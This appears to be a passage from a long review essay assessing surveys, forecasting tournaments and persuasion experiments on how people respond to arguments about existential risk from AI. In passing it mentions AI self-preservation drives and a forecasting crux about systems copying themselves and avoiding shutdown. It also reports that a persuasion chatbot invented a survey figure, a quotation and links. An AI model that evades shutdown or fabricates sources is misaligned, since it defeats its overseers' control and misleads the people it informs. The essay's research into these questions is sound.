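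Gates and Collin Burns then tested whether the choice of text mattered. They showed introductions to AI safety to randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each text. Between 28 and 30 people rated each one. Gates reported in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022) that the researchers preferred technical texts by and for people in their own field to philosophical ones. *More Is Different*, a series of posts by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, did well, while essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which argue more directly that AI could cause a catastrophe, did badly.

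The ratings do not separate style from content. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment, so a researcher could agree with all of them and still find talk of extinction absurd. Another wondered how many people had actually read Carlsmith's report, which takes more than an hour. A talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, did surprisingly well. Some readers feared that choosing texts by popularity would attract people who had been convinced for bad reasons and would do poor research.

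Steinhardt wrote that engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers reason about very advanced systems that do not exist yet. Omohundro and Bostrom took the philosophers' approach, but many of the people who build AI think like the engineers.

### What AI experts had heard of

Field used a survey to test whether researchers doubt the danger because they don't know the argument for it. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also paid for the study.

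Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (Bostrom's term for why most goals lead a system to seek power) or knew only the name. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which understates how many had.) The alignment problem was much better known, with 33% who had never heard of it or knew only the name.

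However, researchers may understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or knew only the name. It means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, which people who train models do routinely. Researchers can likewise have thought about why a machine might resist shutdown without knowing Bostrom's phrase. Just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

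People who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the familiar group had only about 25 members, so 15% is about four people. Across the whole sample, the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. For the belief that people can always turn AIs off, the correlation was −0.30 and the share 9%. These correlations are weak, although Field called the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong.

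Worry about AI may also lead people to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. Almost all of the ten or so safety researchers disagreed that people can always turn AIs off, while academics were close to neutral. Someone who chooses safety research because they are worried will learn its vocabulary at work. A few such people in a sample of 111 can produce a correlation between knowing the vocabulary and being worried, even if learning it never changed anyone's mind.

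The respondents were also less dismissive than the word "sceptic" suggests. Although 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that avoided the subject of extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts did not differ clearly in their effects. Field took this as a sign of settled worldviews. The evidence for that is weak, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. With about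 22 people per text, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Two readers who complained in writing had understood the claim but rejected the kind of evidence it relied on, extrapolation from trends. One compared the claim that AI would improve by so many orders of magnitude in so many years to Kurzweil's extrapolations from Moore's law. The other remarked that if trends predicted the future, "I would be a very rich man investing in the stock market".

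### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, gave doubters much more time. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts on these subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

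Participants worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share good arguments.

The groups remained far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' figures were higher for other dangers too, but the gap was largest for AI.

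The choice of participants may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the wording changed.

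Scott Alexander suggested another explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He thought that many participants had hardly met the argument about AI before, and that some of the "AI experts" might have been people who make robot arms. A couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions might not, in his view, be enough even for a clever person. By then FRI had finished a study that tested this explanation.

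### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

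The sceptics began by reading a long series of essays on AI by Karnofsky. Both groups then posted forecasts and reasons on a private forum and argued about them. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

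Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. An AI that took control but left a large and prosperous population alive would not meet this definition.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. These shifts overstate how well the debate worked. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly cited something they had come to understand better, namely how often other species had died out after humans arose. The sceptics did not move clearly in either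 direction, since their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Like the concerned participants, the sceptics wrote that alignment is technically hard, that instrumental convergence is likely, and that competition discourages caution. Concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is difficult, and that theory is a poor substitute for evidence. The researchers judged the match themselves, however, and some participants still felt the other side had misunderstood them. Participants could also list an argument without having thought it through. But these sceptics knew far more about the case than Field's respondents needed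 to in order to tick "know it well", and they still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

This result may not apply to most sceptics, because the participants had held their low estimates through months of debate in the tournament. FRI had in effect chosen people who were hard to persuade. The study shows that informed, patient doubters exist, but not that most doubters are like them. Small shifts in belief are also common when opponents work together in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

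There is also a mathematical limit on how much people can expect their estimates to change. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who now says 0.1% should therefore see at most a one-in-ten chance of later saying 1%, because a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic who expected to be persuaded would have to raise their estimate now.

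### What the two sides still disagreed about

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. FRI asked for quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The best crux was whether, by 2030, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen.

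Even resolving this crux would barely bring the sides together. One typical pair started 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be about 30 points apart if testers found these abilities and 19 if they didn't, because the concerned partner would react more strongly to either result. Their combined forecasts gave the discovery a 22% chance, so they could expect to end up a little over 21 points apart (0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19). On FRI's logarithmic scale, resolving the crux would close about 5% of the gap.

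The answers to other questions would drive the two groups further apart. Concerned participants would cut their median estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs at all. The sceptics would be more impressed if superforecasters changed their minds. Each group looked to its own peers, probably because it trusted them to respond only to good new evidence. A message from one group's experts may therefore do little to persuade the other group, however clear it is.

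The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88%. But sceptics thought that the remaining tasks could matter a lot, that machines would take longer to master physical work, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

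FRI also asked about a wider set of disasters from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns need not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The groups nearly agree over a thousand-year horizon, and much of their disagreement is about timing.

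The dates reflected more general beliefs. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they required very strong evidence for anything as sudden as extinction within decades. The concerned group started from cases in which other species disappeared after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans spread, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. People form such beliefs over years and from many sources, and an essay about AI gives them little reason to revise them. This explanation fits the results better than unfamiliarity does, but the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote and did not test whether changing one of these beliefs would change the estimate of risk.

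Some sceptics who gave low estimates of the risk still took it seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. Advocates may be able to win such people's support for safety measures without first changing their estimates.

### Who becomes an expert

People who work on AI risk usually think it is greater than others do, but studies of experts rarely show whether the concern or the work came first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts from several continents. Almost 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 46% listed AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones among their areas of expertise. The panel is well qualified to rank the risks, but its answers can't show what a typical computer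 scientist would think after two years of study, because few people who consider the danger imaginary would spend that long studying it.

The same sorting happens on a smaller scale. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, the median survey respondent in the audience already put the chance of disaster between 40% and 60%. Karnofsky, once a doubter, became concerned after long acquaintance with the subject, but FRI's sceptics did not after 80 hours of study. To separate sorting from the effect of learning about the subject, a study would have to follow researchers from before they first encountered the argument, which neither Field nor FRI did.

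### Events since the debates

Some of the assumptions behind the sceptics' doubts have since been tested. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

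These errors are evidence against the assumption that AI would improve slowly. They provide much less evidence about whether a highly capable system would kill everyone, which the tournament's short-term questions did not cover.

Superforecasters have since come to expect a larger impact from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, and repeated one question after nine months. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved without any organised debate. Individually, 74% of respondents stayed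 within one level of their first answer. The question was about the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so the higher ratings do not necessarily mean that respondents became more afraid.

People can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round on AI research in which the groups mostly predicted similar progress. Yet some participants saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would earn companies far more money without extra staff.

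In May and June 2026, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about the risk of an AI incident that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported that their median probability of such an incident by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. This does not mean the two groups' old disagreement about extinction has ended, because such an incident would be far smaller.

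In the same survey, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A sceptic who expects slow progress could therefore accept both median estimates and still put the risk at about 2%.

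## Experiments that gave people an argument and measured the change

The sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2023 spent a median of 80 hours on the argument about the danger from AI and barely changed their estimates. Most members of the public will spend a few minutes on it. To measure how such brief exposure changes beliefs, researchers and campaigners have shown people a paragraph, an article, a video or a talk and asked what they believed afterwards. Preference tests, such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, instead compare the appeal of different themes.

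### Ten arguments and a decoy

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote a list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, then wondered whether the public would agree with them about which were weak. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls they ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again.

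In the largest round, 65% of participants gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate was around 24%, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If those shares describe all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If everyone who changed their answer had chosen a direction by coin toss, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the counts are weak evidence that the arguments raised concern.

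The eleventh argument was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It still ranked third highest for being compelling, and third lowest for raising estimates. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one reader pointed out that people may have rated it as a good argument about music. That could explain the high rating, but not why two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the rankings are rough.

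The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told people that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on extinction or a similar disaster. Several readers noticed that someone who has just answered 24% has a good reason to lower their estimate when they learn that experts say 5%. People may have trusted the experts and found the figure reassuring, so the result doesn't show that they distrust experts. Quoting the 5% figure will probably alarm only people whose own estimate is lower.

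The arguments that raised estimates most were about people and events getting out of control. One was that AI gives some groups the power to impose a future that others would find catastrophic, and another was that it speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies. The argument about capable machines with harmful goals, the one most advocates care about, ranked lower.

Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first round, each argument appeared with a few objections beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. When Grace and Young removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose on average. They did not randomly assign who saw the objections, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

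The format also favoured the objections. In the AI Impacts list, for example, the comparison between AI and a more capable species is followed by the objections about culture and elephants described earlier, and by the point that most colonised countries eventually regained independence, with no reply to any of them. One reader suggested adding an answer to each objection, which would be closer to a real debate. The poll suggests that an argument that gains a little support when people read it alone can lose more than it gained when they also read unanswered objections.

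The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5% to 25%. Those with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Young thought that buttons for "under 1%" and "1% to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, polls with different answer formats can find quite different levels of fear among people with the same beliefs.

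Some answers made little sense. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts called the project a small and scrappy poll, with no careful analysis or error checking. But its decoy is a safeguard that most of the more polished studies lack.

### Headlines, tone and extra detail

A much larger set of experiments tested news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three studies from February to June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups saw five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a comparison group saw nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

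People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster than people who saw none. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the February study and 0.25 in the June one, which is one sixteenth of the scale's range. When the June study used a scale from 1 to 10, the difference was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the range and too small to rule out chance after correcting for the many comparisons.

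The meaning of those ratings is also unclear. The question asked how likely AI was to cause the problem "or be capable of causing" it, so people could raise their rating without thinking extinction would happen. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the ambiguity after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Their main aim was to test the complaint, made by Timnit Gebru and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign of this. In the May study, people who read about extinction thought present harms would have somewhat less impact, but the effect disappeared in June. Participants in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones. These results answer the complaint as it applies to public worry, but they don't show how lawmakers divide their time, which some of the critics had in mind.

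Johanna studied tone in her Oxford master's dissertation, which she summarised on a forum for effective altruists. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI risk, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The hopeful one also described promising work on reducing the danger.

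The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2% of the comparison group gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article (roughly six and 27 people, in groups of about 300). Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the comparison group to choose the lowest rating. The article had this effect even though it seemed less credible.

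Policy views followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as an existing agency regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum omitted this caveat and stated that hope creates greater support. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to favour it, which may explain why the hopeful article did well. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

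Johanna also asked whether people intended to read more about the risks or bring them up in conversation over the next six months. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say yes, but nobody checked whether they went on to do either.

Johanna herself stated most of the cautions that apply to these results. This was her first study of this kind, and she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistics. In the comments, Otto, of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out that each tone had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. The claims about emotions are weaker still, because she controlled which article people read but not what they felt. People who already disliked AI may have felt more fear while reading and also been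 readier to support a pause.

Extra explanation may add little once people know what a danger is. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. described an experiment from October 2025 in which 403 Americans considered 16 worries about AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Of these, 200 were randomly assigned to see one sentence about each worry, and the other 203 saw the same sentence plus a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included the step that the CBS News story left out, illustrated with an AI told to make as much money as possible.

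On a scale from 0 to 4, the longer descriptions raised average concern across all 16 topics by 0.14 points, which chance could explain. Travis M. concluded that more information does not meaningfully increase concern, but the study was too small to show that. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which would be normal for such a scale, the result is consistent with any true effect from roughly zero to 0.3. That range includes the quarter-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found. Concern was also fairly high to begin with, and superintelligence was only one of the 16 topics, so the average is weak evidence about it.

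### Stories, victims and human-like words

Many communicators believe that a story about one person moves people more than statistics do. Tabi Ward led a test of this idea for an honours thesis, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Ward's team showed each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or an AI that designs chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

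Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after the ones about a single victim. The difference was 0.06 points on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.03. With so many participants even a tiny effect can pass a statistical test, and this one was tiny. Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and the team's analysis attributed most of the difference to that. (The caption of one chart states the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

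The team then advised people who warn about existential risk to make it vivid. This advice goes some way beyond the evidence, since most of the stories were based on news reports about harms that had already happened, while a story about superintelligence needs an invented victim. However, the most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was fictional, which does support the advice.

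An experiment on climate change gives reason to doubt that vivid messages lead people to act. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a person in the future, or a similar letter in the voice of their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

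Writers also disagree about whether to describe AI in human terms, as Urban did when he called his note-writing machine "she". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording matters in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets described what the systems "think" and "decide", and the other half used mechanical terms for the same content. Participants had to pass a reading test to confirm that they had taken in the text.

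On 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, the combined results favoured the conclusion that the two wordings had about the same effect. The remaining measure was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues cautioned that years of exposure might have effects that one session did not. But for a single article, a writer probably loses little by choosing the clearer wording.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 other people a packet they named "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. The packet seems to have made people more negative about AI in general without clearly persuading them of the argument's conclusion.

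The Doomsday result comes only from comparing readers' answers before and after reading. On safety testing and loss of control, readers also answered different questions each time, always in the same order, so some of the change in views on safety testing may come from the questions. The evidence for a change in views on societal impact is stronger, because readers answered the same question both times and the change was far larger than chance would produce.

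### Articles and videos without a comparison group

The Existential Risk Observatory carried out some of the earliest studies of how the public responds to warnings about AI. Otto (2023) summarised one that Alexia Georgiadis ran in December 2022 in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. The participants were 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, and each group read or watched one item, such as a Vox article, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie or a CNN report. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterwards.

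Participants also named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. If someone added AI to the list or moved it up after the article or video, Georgiadis counted this as increased awareness. On average, 40% of people showed an increase, ranging from 26% to 64% across the ten items. It is perhaps more surprising that most people neither added AI nor moved it up, since they had just read or watched a warning about this danger.

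One reader objected that the method treated a fall as no change. Applied to the AI Impacts poll, it would have counted the one person in five who became more worried but not the 15% who became less worried. Georgiadis's average estimates avoid this problem because they include people who moved down. The forecaster Peter Wildeford added that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall.

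Videos appeared to work better than articles, but the items also differed in source, length and content. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large randomised experiments on political messages, in which video made people more likely than text did to believe an event had happened but was only slightly more persuasive. One commenter credited the strong result for the CNN report to Stephen Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the report was an interview with James Barrat, the documentary maker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had not performed unusually well.

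The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction rose by about 11 points after a Time article by Yudkowsky and by about four points after one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, also in Time. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Items from outlets that people trusted tended to be more effective, though seven items are too few to establish a pattern.

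The share of people who mentioned AI before they had read anything also rose, from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made AI a frequent topic in the news. This is an increase of 78%, not the 178% that the Existential Risk Observatory reported. Only the earlier group included Dutch people.

Noah Wilson reported an even more encouraging result around the start of 2025. He asked 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, to read one of four short texts and then say how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. They read for three minutes on average, and 79% said they were more concerned. Wilson concluded that short explanations are highly effective. But he asked people only once, after the reading, so the result depends on their own judgement of how much their concern had changed. Asking people how a text affected them also suggests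 that it should have had an effect.

Wilson assigned people to the four texts at random, so he could compare their effects. A story about gradually losing control did best. A text explaining why AI systems take goals literally and seek resources, the core of Omohundro's and Bostrom's case, did worst. But with 25 people per text, chance could account for the differences. Wilson also described an effect size of 0.228 as a moderate impact on concern, but it measures how much results differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people.

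### A chatbot and a talk

Unlike a written text, a chatbot can respond to each reader's doubts. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) introduced a chatbot that asks visitors why they doubt that AI is likely to kill everyone and then answers their objections. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people of an existential risk.) Visitors could rate a reply on a scale from "Not at all" helpful to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46.

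The scale measured helpfulness and persuasion together, although a reply can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Its creator acknowledged that people who leave ratings may be unusual. Some of the zeros came from people who already agreed, and some high scores came from AI safety researchers, who presumably had not changed their minds either. In the comments on *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory suggested questioning a few hundred paid participants before and after a conversation, which would at least separate persuasion from helpfulness.

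A forum user called titotal also caught the chatbot inventing a survey figure of 69%, a quotation and several links. MikhailSamin replied that the site carried a notice about false links, and that the chatbot had said in the same conversation that most experts do not expect doom. Another user asked whether the method would work equally well for false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines are dangerous.

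In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with a chatbot that argued either for or against it, typically for five to ten minutes. The chatbots could persuade people to believe the theories. A high score for a chatbot that warns about AI would therefore show that it is persuasive, but not that its argument is sound.

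The most detailed before-and-after study took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised common objections, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

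People who said they had heard less about the argument before the event changed their views more, according to a table in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
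| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. No self-described expert raised their estimate, but only two people lowered theirs (20%). Kestin and Soares suggested that experts may have given more weight to objections, such as that language models may be better at understanding human values because they learned from human writing. Experts may also have heard Soares's points before, and so had little reason to change their minds in either direction.

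Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares took the general rise in confidence as a sign that people had gained clarity. They may be right, but the Mandarin speakers described earlier were very confident about messages they had misunderstood, and nobody at Harvard asked the audience to explain the argument.

The response options may have pushed answers up. Participants chose from seven ranges, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle and only two options below 20%. If buttons for very low numbers make low answers feel acceptable, as Young suspected, a scale centred on 50% may make high answers feel acceptable too. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes disaster more likely than if governments stepped in.

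Soares, the president of an organisation that wants to persuade the public, was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he was helping to measure how persuasive he had been. Kestin, the other author, had led the discussion. They reported the fall among experts and listed the study's main weaknesses, so there is no sign that they hid unwelcome results. But a repeat by researchers with no part in the event would be more convincing.

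### Why the uncontrolled studies look more impressive

Four sets of results used roughly similar questions about the probability of disaster.

| Study | What people received | Average rise in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | One short argument | 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | One article or video | 6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | One article or video | 4 to 11 points |
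| Harvard, March 2026 | An hour of talk and discussion | 6.4 points |

Some of the gap is probably real, because an hour with a speaker or a full article can explain more than a few lines of text. The studies' methods also affect the size of the gap.

Self-selection affected the Harvard and chatbot results most. People who left the talk early, or who found it absurd and ignored the second survey, are not among the 89. A random sample of the public might have included more people who dismissed the talk or reacted against it.

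Participants may also have given the answer they thought would please the questioner. A comparison group that reads nothing only partly solves this problem, because its members get no hint of the answer the researchers want. Some of the effect that Johanna and Hoes and Gilardi measured may therefore be politeness too. The music decoy is a better test because its readers were told that they were reading about a threat to humanity but were given no reason to believe it, so any rise it caused was not due to the reasoning.

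Asking people to think can also change their answers. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, notes that explaining a belief can expose gaps in it before the chatbot says anything. The measured change may therefore depend on whether people rate the belief before or after they explain it. The researchers had one group discuss an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. This also controls for the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give less extreme ones later. That tendency matters a lot in a study that recruits only believers, but less in the studies of AI risk, most of which did not select people by their views.

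Finally, all of these researchers asked their last question within minutes of the message, when it was fresh and any alarm it had caused was strongest. The effects may therefore be less useful to a campaign than they look, in studies with and without comparison groups.

### Whether the change lasts

No published study appears to have measured people's views again weeks after giving them an argument about AI risk. Otto cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist, which would reduce the Existential Risk Observatory's 6.8 points to 3.4. If some of the 6.8 points came from respondents being polite, the lasting change would be smaller still. The Observatory acknowledged in its second study that it had measured only short-term effects.

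The closest evidence comes from chatbot conversations about other subjects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect was still present two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

Sheen (2025) followed people for longer in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. The 632 American participants gave their views on whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their own opinion. The others spent about four minutes with a chatbot that argued for legal sales by appealing to the general good, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story.

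All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. After seven weeks, only the story still had a detectable effect. After 18 weeks, Sheen still found a detectable change when he combined the four groups. By then only 350 of the original participants were answering, or about 70 per group, so a modest effect in any one group would have been easy to miss. The people who kept answering may also have been more interested in the subject than those who dropped out.

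Both studies used conversation, which Sheen expected to have longer-lasting effects than reading because people have to put their own thoughts into words and respond to objections. If that is right, the effects of articles and headlines about AI would probably fade faster. Sheen also found that people with a vivid memory of the conversation changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People may keep a new opinion after forgetting the reasons for it, and would then struggle to defend it against a critic.

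Measuring whether a message's effect lasts would be harder for AI than for kidney sales, because AI is in the news every day. Researchers would have to question the comparison group again at the same time as the group that received the message, to separate the message's effect from that of the news.

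## Tests of which message moves people most

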